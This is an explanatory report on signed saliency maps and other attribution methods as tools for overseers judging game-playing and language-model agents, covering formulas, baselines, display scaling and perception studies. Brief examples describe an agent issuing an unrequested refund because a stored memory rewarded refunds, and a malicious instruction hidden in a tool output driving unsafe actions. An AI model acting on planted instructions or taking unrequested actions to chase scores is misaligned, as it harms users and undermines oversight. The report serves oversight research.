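# Do signed saliency displays help people judge AI agents correctly?

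## What signed saliency displays show and what overseers must judge

A signed saliency display is a picture that marks which parts of an AI system's input raised one of its outputs and which parts lowered it. Researchers draw such pictures to explain image classifiers and game-playing programs. Overseers, the people who must judge what an AI agent is doing, why, and whether to intervene, might use them too.

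A 2020 interface for the platform game CoinRun showed a game frame beside two faded copies of it, one titled "good news" and the other "bad news". In a frame where the player's character is in mid-air, with a coin to its right and a buzzsaw just below, a patch of color might cover the coin in the "good news" copy and the buzzsaw in the "bad news" copy. A viewer would probably conclude that the program has picked out the coin and the saw, will steer clear of the saw, is trying to collect coins, and plays sensibly. Only the first conclusion comes more or less straight from the panels. The others are inferences, which can be wrong even when the panels are accurate.

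### Agents, outputs and attributions

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Most game-playing agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent to collect as much reward (usually points) as it can over time. The policy, or actor, chooses the agent's actions. The value function, or critic, estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from its current state. An action value, or Q-value, is the estimated future reward of taking one particular action in that state. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average of its action values $Q(s,a)$, weighted by how often the policy picks each action $a$. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) give this standard relation in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

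An attribution is a number for how much one part of an input contributed to a chosen output. A saliency map is a picture of these numbers laid over the input. Attributions are measured against a reference input called a baseline. *Captum: A Unified and Generic Model Interpretability Library for PyTorch* describes a baseline as the absence of some feature. For images, common baselines are a black image, a white image, or the average of the two.

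Suppose the platform game pays one reward, for reaching the coin, so that the value function amounts to an estimated chance of success. It gives 0.70 for the baseline and 0.75 for the actual frame. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.05 into +0.12 for the coin and −0.07 for the buzzsaw, with nothing for the rest of the screen. (Some methods, integrated gradients among them, make the shares add up to the difference like this. Others don't.)

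Those signs apply to the value function and can flip for another output. The saw lowers the estimated chance of success, but it may well raise the probability of the action "jump", since it is a good reason to jump. The same saw would then have a negative sign in the critic's map and a positive sign in the actor's map for "jump", and both maps would be correct. A viewer who doesn't know which output a map explains can't interpret its signs.

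Iyer and colleagues used a simpler kind of attribution, object saliency, on an agent that played Ms. Pacman. Their software finds each object on the screen, paints it over with the background color, and runs the network again. The score for an object is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $s_o$ is the same screen without the object. A positive $w$ marks what they call a "good" object. A negative $w$ marks a "bad" one, because the action looks better once the object has gone. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they moved from pixels to objects: a pixel map of the same scene picked out a vague region, and nobody could tell from it which objects had mattered.

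### Four ways to draw the same numbers

Four displays are common. Here is how the coin and the saw would look in each.

| Display | Coin (+0.12) | Buzzsaw (−0.07) | What the viewer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split panels, each with its own scale | Full color, "good news" panel | Full color, "bad news" panel | Which effect was larger |
| One map in two colors, centered on zero | Full strength, first color | 58% strength, second color | Opposite effects that cancel at one spot |
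| Positive part only | Full color | Blank | Everything that lowered the output |
| Strength only | Full color | Same color at 58% strength | The direction of every effect |

The loss in the split view is easy to overlook because it comes from the scaling rather than the layout. When a user asks for positive values, Captum's drawing code sets all negative values to zero and divides the rest by roughly the largest one. It treats negative values the same way when the user asks for those. The saw therefore looks as vivid as the coin, and would even if its attribution were −0.001. Captum warns the user only when the scaling value falls below 0.00001. A designer who knows about this can fix it by giving both panels the same scale, but the viewer must still combine the panels mentally to get the net effect.

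A single map in two colors shows both signs on one scale, so viewers can compare the coin and the saw. But it can still mislead them. Captum adds up each pixel's color channels before it draws anything, so a pixel with +0.3 in its red channel and −0.3 in its blue channel appears blank, as if it had no influence. This also affects Captum's other displays, because the sum comes before the choice of sign. A map can also mislead when zero isn't at the center of the color scale. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the drawing functions of another attribution library, gives an example with values from −0.5 to 1.0. If the software stretches that range over a blue-white-red scale, zero lands a third of the way along, in pale blue, and the attribution seems mostly negative when it isn't. According to the guide, both the stretching and the blue-white-red scale are defaults.

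Color conventions differ between libraries. In Captum's two-color default, red marks what lowered the output, while in Zennit's it marks what raised it. An overseer who switches tools without reading the legend would get every sign backwards.

Maps that show only the positive part come mostly from image classification, where the best-known example is Grad-CAM. It makes a map for one class, say "cat", then replaces every negative value with zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, report that leaving out this last step raised their error by 15.3%, and they interpret negative values as a sign of confusion between several classes in the same picture. That is a fair reason to remove them when the task is to find the cat, but a poor one in the platform game, where the saw would vanish from the map. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*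 (2022), some implementations called Grad-CAM also discard negative gradients earlier in the calculation, so two maps with the same label can omit different things.

Captum draws strength-only maps by default. They are also common in work on agents, often because the calculation removes the sign before the map is drawn. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur one patch of the screen at a time and square the resulting change in the agent's output, so the result is never negative. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) present VisionMask, which makes a separate map for each available action, with values from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (important). Having separate maps for "brake" and "accelerate" recovers some of the information a sign would give, but the scale has no value for a pixel that makes braking less likely.

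### What an overseer has to judge

A saliency map directly shows only which features mattered for the output it explains. Overseers usually want to know more than that.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate several of these further questions with a small grid world where a trained agent controls a soldier, skeletons are attacking, and a villager needs protection. The first question is what the soldier will do next, and the answer is that it will move north. The second is what its goal is. The goal is to protect the villager, though a viewer might have guessed that it was only to kill skeletons. The third is what the soldier is trying to do over the next few moves, which is to cross the nearest bridge. The fourth is what would have to change for it to act differently. If the villager stood three tiles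 nearer, the soldier would have time to attack the closest skeleton. A saliency map with bright patches on the villager and a skeleton is compatible with all of these answers and with many wrong ones.

The questions also differ in how useful their answers are. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a prediction of the next action is easy to check, but an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, and nobody can review an explanation for each. Questions about goals cover more of the agent's behavior but are harder to test, since the experimenter needs several agents with different known goals.

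A display can help with one judgment and mislead on another. In the 2018 experiment by Iyer and colleagues, participants watched clips of the Ms. Pacman agent and predicted its next move, half using screenshots and half using object saliency maps. In one clip, the agent could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to turn left, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected it to go down. This clip was a favorable case, and over all ten clips the groups scored about the same (58.0% with maps, 56.5% with screenshots). Still, it shows how a map might help. The participants' own idea of good play suggested the wrong move, and the map led many of them to predict the right one.

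Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pacman agents on four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal. One of the four kinds of explanation tested was a strength-only saliency map of whatever most influenced the agent's next action. People who used it were right 22.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. For each goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent had learned to lose its life as fast as possible, participants most often said that it was trying to eat dots. The study compared explanations with each other and with chance, but not with a bare screenshot, so it can't establish that the map made people worse at identifying goals. It suggests that a map of what influences the next action gives people very little help in identifying the goal.

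Overseers must separately judge whether the agent has a fault. Greydanus and colleagues wanted their maps to reveal whether agents make decisions "for the right or wrong reasons", but judging that requires a standard for what the right reasons are, which no map contains. If the saw stays dark on the map, the agent may have failed to detect it, or the saw may be out of reach and the agent is right to ignore it.

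Finally, the overseer has to decide how sure to be of each of these answers, and feeling helped is a poor guide to that. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, over 89% of the 63 participants found the VisionMask maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions, but that figure doesn't measure whether their understanding was correct.

### Game agents and language-model agents

Most of the evidence on these judgments comes from games, largely for practical reasons. A game frame is a picture, so a saliency map can be laid over it. Experimenters can replay a scene exactly or remove an object from it. They can also retrain the agent with a different reward, as Towers and colleagues did, so they know which goal participants should name. Games remain the usual choice. Zuo and colleagues, for example, tested VisionMask on five video games and a driving simulator. But studies with people are scarce.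 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in 12 of 49 papers, and a 2024 survey that Towers and colleagues cite found them in 16 of 74.

Many agents now in use are language models that call tools to search the web, update records or cancel bookings, and their input is very different from a game frame. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) define such an agent's policy over its whole interaction history, which includes the user's request, retrieved memories, tool results, and the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions. In one of their examples, a customer asks for news of a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. No step fails and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors would not reveal the cause, which is a stored memory that refunds had earned high scores.

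To find such causes, Qian and colleagues reveal the history to the model one piece at a time and record how much each piece changes the log-probability of the final action. The change can be positive or negative, so in principle one could show an overseer the passages that made the refund more likely next to those that made it less likely. But they select the highest-scoring sentences, which amounts to showing only the positive part.

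It is also less clear what "mattered" means when an agent's history is long. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, annotated more than 1,300 agent histories, and for some unsafe actions they had to separate a root cause, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, from the later steps that carried it forward. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, argue that one action can have several correct explanations. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, a single heat map would blend the sources of the decision to cancel (the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation) with the source of the reservation number (the customer's request).

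Liu and colleagues also address a problem that game researchers rarely face. Overseers often reach an agent only through a company's interface and can't compute anything inside it. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate gradients in small stand-in models and keep only the strength of each gradient. The resulting scores measure how sensitive the stand-ins are to each part of the history, which they treat as a clue to what the agent relied on. Their full system found the right source for 64.5% of test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tested. At that rate, about one in three explanations given to an overseer would start from the wrong source.

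## What a positive or negative sign can mean mathematically

A viewer who reads a signed display correctly and knows which output it explains still needs to know the formula behind the map to interpret a minus sign on the buzzsaw. The two most relevant formulas here are integrated gradients, which the CoinRun interface used, and object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues used for Ms. Pacman. Each gives the sign an exact meaning that is narrower than "the agent treats the saw as bad".

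### Two formulas and their signs

Integrated gradients can explain an output in terms of pixels or in terms of a hidden layer, one of the network's intermediate stages. The CoinRun interface used a hidden layer that picks out whole objects. Write the value function as $V(x) = F(h(x))$, where $h$ turns the frame $x$ into a list of activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and $F$ turns those activations into a value. Now choose a baseline $h^0$ and move from it to the actual activations in a straight line:

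$$\gamma(t) = h^0 + t\,(h - h^0), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along this line is a sum with one term per activation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - h_i^0)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(t)).$$

Each term is the distance that activation $i$ has to travel, multiplied by the sensitivity of $F$ to it at that point. The attribution of activation $i$ is its own term, added up over the whole trip:

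$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - h_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

Adding the attributions together puts the full rate of change back under the integral, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = F(h) - F(h^0).$$

This property is called completeness. It fixes the total but not the split, since a curved path between the same endpoints gives the same total and may divide it differently. (The CoinRun interface took all-zero activations as its baseline and approximated the integral from ten points, so its parts add up only approximately.)

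The sign of $\mathrm{IG}_i$ therefore depends on whether the activation is above or below its baseline and whether $F$ slopes up or down on average along the way. If activations can't be negative and the baseline is zero, only the average slope matters. But the slope at the current activation can have the opposite sign from the average. For example, take a single activation with $F(h) = 4h(1-h)$, which peaks at $h = 0.5$. At $h = 0.8$, the attribution from baseline 0 is +0.64, but the slope is −2.4, so increasing the activation slightly would lower the output.

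Object saliency, $Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$, is the network's Q-value for an action on the original screen minus its Q-value when one object is painted out and nothing else changes. A positive sign means that this edit lowered the Q-value. This is exactly true of the network because both values are computed directly, without a path or an average. However, the scores need not sum to any particular total, and the edited screen may be one that could never occur in the game. Zuo and colleagues raise the second point against all methods that alter the input by a fixed rule.

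### Compared with what?

If a model's output is twice a pixel's brightness, $f(x) = 2x$, and the pixel has brightness 0.4, integrated gradients gives $2 \times (0.4 - 0) = +0.8$ from a black baseline (0) and $2 \times (0.4 - 1) = -1.2$ from a white baseline (1). Both are correct, because the gray pixel raises the output compared with black and lowers it compared with white. A viewer who takes the minus sign to mean that brightening the pixel would lower the output is wrong, since brightening it always raises this output.

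A designer can switch between these two answers without meaning to. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit networks that compute the same thing, one taking pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. When the baseline was a black image for both, the difference disappeared.

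In a hidden layer, the comparison is harder to describe. Setting all activations to zero may not correspond to any frame of the game, so a viewer can't picture what the saw is being compared with. Zero was a sensible baseline for CoinRun in one respect, because the value function at zero was on the order of its average. A negative total therefore means roughly "worse than a typical state". This reading doesn't extend to the individual parts, because the derivation doesn't give each part its own typical level.

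### Features that appear together

The developers of the CoinRun interface offered a toy case as a guess at why some of their own maps had unexpected signs. Suppose the estimated chance of success ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and that a coin and a long wall always appear there together. Training can then produce either of these networks:

| On screen | Network A (coin +1, wall +1) | Network B (coin +3, wall −1) |
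|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin alone | +1 | +3 |
| Wall alone | +1 | −1 |

Nothing in the training levels distinguishes them. A map of network B puts the wall in the "bad news" panel, which accurately describes B's arithmetic. It implies that B's estimate will drop if a wall appears without a coin, a situation nobody has seen yet. It does not imply that walls are dangerous in this game, or that B's estimate falls when the end of the level comes into view.

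The wall's sign can also change with the attribution method, even for the same network. SHAP, a widely used method, credits each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. It therefore needs a rule for filling in features not yet revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, distinguishes an interventional rule, which ignores the known features when filling in the rest, from a conditional rule, which fills in whatever usually accompanies the known features. Suppose the coin and the wall always appear together, in half of all frames. For network B, the interventional rule gives the coin +1.5 and the wall −0.5. The conditional rule gives the same total but assigns +0.5 to each, because seeing a wall is good evidence that a coin is there too. An overseer who wants to know how the network works needs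 the interventional version, and the taxonomy recommends that anyone who publishes such numbers name the version used.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a more general result about correlated features, though it concerns the order of importance rather than the sign. No ranking of such features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and rank every feature. For two interchangeable features, retraining with a new random seed reverses their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties.

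*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes a stricter remedy that does apply to signs. A display would show a feature's sign only if every model with good enough performance agrees on it. In the toy case, it would mark the coin as positive and leave the wall blank. This rule is good for learning about the game but less suited to an overseer, who is responsible for one particular agent. If that agent is network B, the overseer needs to see the minus sign on the wall, and the rule would hide it.

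### Bad for the agent but irrelevant to its choice

An agent choosing between left and right estimates $Q(\text{left}) = 5$ and $Q(\text{right}) = 4$, so it goes left. With the enemy painted out, the estimates are 8 and 7. The enemy's object saliency is therefore $5 - 8 = -3$ for left and $4 - 7 = -3$ for right, which makes it a "bad" object for either action. But the agent goes left with or without the enemy. The saliency map is accurate, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent went left because of the enemy.

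The repair is to explain the difference between the two actions:

$$D(s) = Q(s,\text{left}) - Q(s,\text{right}).$$

The enemy's score for $D = Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right})$ is $(5-4) - (8-7) = 0$, so the enemy does not appear on the map for $D$. Suppose there is also a coin, and painting it out lowers $Q(\text{left})$ from 5 to 3 and $Q(\text{right})$ from 4 to 3.5. The coin scores +2 for left, +0.5 for right and +1.5 for the difference. Because 1.5 is more than left's lead of 1, the agent would have gone right without the coin. Neither the left score nor the right score alone supports that conclusion. Integrated gradients allows the same subtraction if both maps use the same baseline and path, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

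Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found this problem in chess. In one position, the chess engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the estimated value of every move, so the formula used by Iyer and colleagues marks it as important. Puri and colleagues first convert the action values into shares that add up to 1:

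$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

They then measure how much the chosen action's share falls when a piece is removed. In the enemy example, the share of "left" is 0.73 both before and after the enemy is removed, so the enemy scores zero. A second step reduces the score of any piece whose removal mainly changes the other moves' shares relative to one another. The final score runs from 0 to 1, so it reflects a piece's effect on the choice but cannot show that the piece counts against the chosen move. The plain difference $D$ captures both.

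Maps of the policy can have the same problem. A policy network usually produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the formula above. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient to anything while leaving every probability unchanged. So two agents that behave identically in every situation can have opposite signs in their maps for "jump" if the software explains the logit. The added function cancels out of probabilities and of differences between logits, so either is safer to explain.

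In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built the comparison into the agent. For each action, their agent predicts future quantities that people can understand, such as changes in tilt and in distance to the landing area in a game about landing a spacecraft. It computes each action value from those predictions. To explain why it prefers action $a$ to action $b$, they run integrated gradients with the predictions for $b$ as the baseline, so the parts sum to $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$. Each part is thus measured against a natural reference point, the outcomes the agent predicts for $b$.

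Such explanations can be long, so Lin and colleagues shorten them to the smallest set of positive parts that outweighs all the negative parts. If the positive parts are 5, 3 and 1 and the negative parts total 6, the 5 and the 3 are enough. Someone must choose the quantities in advance and train the agent to use them, so the method cannot explain an existing agent.

Explaining the difference between two actions requires someone to choose which alternative to compare against. In CoinRun, which has nine actions, each action has eight alternatives. People also may not find these contrastive explanations easier to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which participants often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones and never did worse with them, at least when the complete explanations were of reasonable size.

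The gap between value and choice is widest in agents with a separate actor and critic. The critic helps to train the policy but doesn't choose the actions, so a minus sign in the critic's map explains a forecast. If the critic is wrong about the saw, even a perfect map of the critic reproduces the error. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate three things that a map might explain: the agent's behavior, the outcomes that follow from it, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often conflated the three and never explained outcomes at all.

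### Features that act together

Let $x_1$ be the agent's speed to the right and $x_2$ the object to its right, +1 for a coin and −1 for a saw. Let the output be their product, $f = x_1 x_2$. An agent moving at speed 1 toward a saw is at $(1, -1)$, where $f = -1$. Take $(0, 0)$ as the baseline.

Setting the speed to zero changes the output from −1 to 0, so the removal method gives the speed a score of −1. Removing the saw also changes the output from −1 to 0, so the saw gets −1 as well. A viewer who added the scores would expect removing both to raise the output by 2, but it only raises it by 1.

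For integrated gradients, the path is $(t, -t)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = -t$, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = t$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 \times \int_0^1 (-t)\,dt = -0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (-1) \times \int_0^1 t\,dt = -0.5.$$

These sum to −1, as completeness requires, but the even split is a convention, since neither factor has any effect without the other. Although both attributions are negative, a small increase in $x_1$ at this point lowers the output (the agent runs at the saw faster), while a small increase in $x_2$ raises it. If a coin replaces the saw, both attributions become +0.5, so the negative attribution to speed applies to the frame with the saw and not to speed in general.

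Removal has the opposite problem when either of two objects is enough to produce an effect. Suppose two saws block the path and one alone would make it impassable. Painting out either one changes nothing, so object saliency gives both a score of zero and leaves the map blank where the path is impassable. This example illustrates another objection from Zuo and colleagues, that altering one region at a time misses the joint effect of several.

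Signs that change with context are common in practice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of AI-written explanations of credit risk, measured how often each feature's attribution had its more common sign. The rate was 79% for the most consistent features but 53%, close to chance, for the applicant's income, the input to which the model's output was most sensitive. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the effect of income depended on the size of the loan. "Income raised this applicant's risk" can therefore be true even when "income raises risk" is false. An overseer who forms a rule about saws after watching a few clips of an agent is generalizing from particular cases in the same way.

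### Cancellation before the viewer sees anything

Suppose two neighboring positions have attributions of +5 and −4, and the software merges them into one patch. It can add first and split by sign afterward, which gives

$$\max(0,\ 5 - 4) = 1$$

in the positive panel and nothing in the negative one. Or it can split first and add afterward, which gives 5 in the positive panel and 4 in the negative one. The net effect is +1 both ways. In the first display, the patch looks like a minor piece of good news. In the second, it is a serious conflict that the good news narrowly wins. For an overseer these are very different situations, because in the second a small change on either side could reverse the result.

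Captum sums the color channels before it draws anything. The same choice of whether to add first arises in a hidden layer, which may have dozens of activations at each position, so a coin detector at +5 and a saw detector at −4 can be active at the same position. There is no standard order of operations. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark for image explanations, lists ten ways to merge the channels, four of which set negative values to zero first. It reports whichever way scored best for each method. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs positive maps, but it doesn't guide the designer of a signed display.

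Cancellation also happens inside integrated gradients, before any merging. If the output is $4h(1-h)$, increasing the activation $h$ from 0 to 1 first raises the output by 1 and then lowers it by 1. The activation's attribution is therefore zero, the same as for an activation with no influence.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) treats the meaning of the sign as a choice and compares two versions of a new method. One adds up the strength of a feature's influence regardless of direction, and the other lets opposite directions cancel. The first version can still produce negative scores, but the minus sign means something different. At each step, this version takes the sign from the change in the overall output, which is the same for all features. A feature therefore gets a negative score if it was influential while the output was falling,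 even if that feature was pushing the output up. A viewer couldn't tell from the picture which meaning the sign has.

### Formal limits on inferring behavior

A careful designer could hope to deal with each of the problems so far. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for one important kind of inference, even the most careful reading of the numbers is not enough.

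Their theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. (Caraker and colleagues summarize the theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

Now imagine a user who wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly from its current value, and who decides by any rule based on the attributions. Let the specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises, and the sensitivity its guaranteed chance of being right when the output falls. "Guaranteed" means for every model in the class, including the least favorable. The theorem is

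$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin achieves one half for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof is easy to see with one feature. Suppose the model outputs 0.70 at the baseline of 0 and 0.75 at the current input of 1. Completeness then requires an attribution of +0.05, whatever the model does in between. One such model's output can be rising at 1, while another's is falling after an earlier peak. Both have the same attribution, so no rule based on it can determine whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the argument to many features by using models that ignore all but one. Object saliency is not complete, as the speed and saw example showed, but the one-feature example applies to it too. Object saliency gives the exact effect of removing the saw, but it doesn't guarantee how the output would change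 if the saw moved slightly to the left.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and for linear models attributions recover the model's behavior.

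Bilodeau and colleagues give two responses to the objection that training doesn't pick the least favorable model. The first averages over a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose $n = 2$ and the baseline inputs have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At $x = 1$, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The attribution is therefore negative while the function is rising whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws. Their general result puts the error rate between a quarter and a half.

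The second answer comes from an experiment in which researchers trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on images. None of these networks was an agent, and the image features were single pixels, which are much smaller than a coin or a saw.

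In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. A gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because it gives the exact slope at one point but the function can do anything a short distance away. SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative when the model's complexity is limited, such as by a cap on how steep and curved the function can be, or on the depth of the tree. The proofs concern tabular data, so applying them to game frames is an extrapolation. But they suggest that an overseer would learn more from a saliency map together with evidence about how smoothly the agent's outputs change than from the map alone.

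Two October 2026 studies of trained language models had mixed results. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), the sign of an attribution correctly predicted whether an edit to the model's internal activations would raise or lower a measured output in 73 of 82 cases, far better than guessing. This is the best evidence here that signs can be trusted for small, well-defined changes. But the researchers chose this measure after their test of the average effect had failed, so the result needs to be replicated.

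*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on features that another tool had extracted from inside a language model. Most of the links between attributions and measured effects disappeared after statistical correction. Accuracy on direction was also separate from accuracy on importance, since explanations of single inputs were better than averaged explanations on direction but not on importance. SHAP was well above chance at finding features for sentiment when the experimenters had added the sentiment to a text (0.79, where 0.5 is guessing), but no better than chance when they had deleted it (0.52 and 0.51). If this holds for agents, an overseer should be especially careful about assuming that nothing in a blank area mattered.

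Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then testing it directly, by changing the model's input many times and recording the output. Their example has ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is infeasible for every pixel on a screen but much more practical for objects. A frame with ten objects has 1,024 combinations of objects present and absent, and an auditor could run the network on all of them and look up the effect of any removal. Questions about moving an object would need further runs.

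## How people read color, size and side-by-side panels

Overseers see attributions as colored patches. To work out from a patch that, say, "the saw lowered the estimate by 0.07", they have to judge the attribution's strength from the patch's color or size, work out its sign from the color or panel, and weigh it against other patches. People make errors at each step, and experimenters have measured some of these errors. Most of the measurements come from charts and simple shapes, and the rest from highlighted text and photographs, so applying them to split attribution panels always involves some extrapolation.

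### Judging strength from length, area and color

This research starts with Cleveland and McGill's *Graphical Perception* (1984), which identified the elementary judgments people make when they read numbers from a graph and proposed an order from most to least accurate. *Let's Get Vysical* (2023) lists that order as position, length, direction, angle, slope, area, volume, shading and color saturation. Most saliency maps rely on shading and color saturation, the two judgments ranked least accurate.

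Cleveland and McGill later tested six of the judgments in *An experiment in graphical perception*. Two kinds of position judgment were the most accurate, length came second, angle and slope third, and area last. Heer and Bostock repeated their work with paid online participants in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010). The order largely held, according to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), which is otherwise a critique of this kind of study. But this order describes an average viewer. Davis, Pu and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Ranking* that people may differ in how well they read each type of display, so the best format for one overseer may not be the best for another.

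Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, measured these abilities without a surrounding chart. They showed 105 people a single shape, such as a line or a filled square, and asked for its length, area or color as a percentage of the maximum. They averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale, using $\log_2(\text{error} + 1/8)$. Converting their averages back gives these typical errors:

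| What people judged | Typical error (share of the full range) |
|---|---|
| Tilt of a line | 9% |
| Length | 11% |
| Color saturation | 15% |
| Area | 19% |
| Lightness | 21% |
| (Random answers) | 27% |

Color did badly partly because of the experimental set-up. Participants could judge length against a visible frame around each shape, but they had to remember the color scale from a strip they saw beforehand. They also used their own uncalibrated screens. People might read color more accurately in a saliency map with a visible legend, although most overseers won't have calibrated screens either.

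People consistently overestimated area. On average, their answers followed the true share of the maximum area raised to the power 0.424, so they would judge a square with a quarter of the maximum area to have about 56% of it. This matters for the CoinRun panels because their developers smoothed each attribution over neighboring positions so that viewers could judge its strength by the area it covers.

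Suppose the coin's patch has an area of 12 and the saw's patch an area of 7, in proportion to their attributions of +0.12 and −0.07. The saw's patch is 58% as large as the coin's, but it would look about 80% as large:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{12}\right)^{0.424} \approx 0.80.$$

A viewer who subtracted one apparent size from the other would put the net gain at about 0.025, half its true value of 0.05. With a milder exponent of 0.7, from University of Auckland lecture notes on graphs, the saw would look 69% as large. Both exponents imply that viewers will overrate the weaker of two effects, though neither comes from tests of colored patches on a game frame.

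Lee and colleagues also flashed displays for a tenth of a second and asked people whether each one contained an odd one out. People detected differences in area more often than any other kind, though the researchers warn that other cues in the images may have helped. A large patch is therefore a good way to get an overseer's attention, even though it doesn't show well how much the object under it matters.

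In another task, 150 people judged whether two shapes were the same or different. The smallest difference in saturation they could detect grew steadily with the intensity of the color. Strong attributions must therefore differ more than weak ones do before people can tell them apart. This is inconvenient because an overseer will usually care most about the strong ones.

### Scaling the panels

A saliency display needs a rule for which attribution gets the strongest color. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts with a separate scale for each sign, as in Captum. Positive attributions are green, negative ones are red, and the largest value of each sign gets a brightness of 255, the maximum on a standard display.

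Suppose the strongest positive attribution in a frame is +0.90 and the strongest negative one is −0.05. The positive effect is 18 times as large. Here is the brightness that each gets under three rules:

| Scaling | +0.90 | −0.05 | Ratio on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each panel divided by its own maximum | 255 | 255 | 1 to 1 |
| Both panels divided by 0.90 | 255 | 14 | 18 to 1 |
| Both panels divided by 0.25, with anything above that cut to 255 | 255 | 51 | 5 to 1 |

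The shared scale in the second row restores the true ratio, but it may make the weak effect too faint to see. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a pixel with a brightness of about 10 is indistinguishable from black, while one at about 50 is visible. The third rule, clipping, keeps the −0.05 visible but makes +0.25 and +0.90 look the same.

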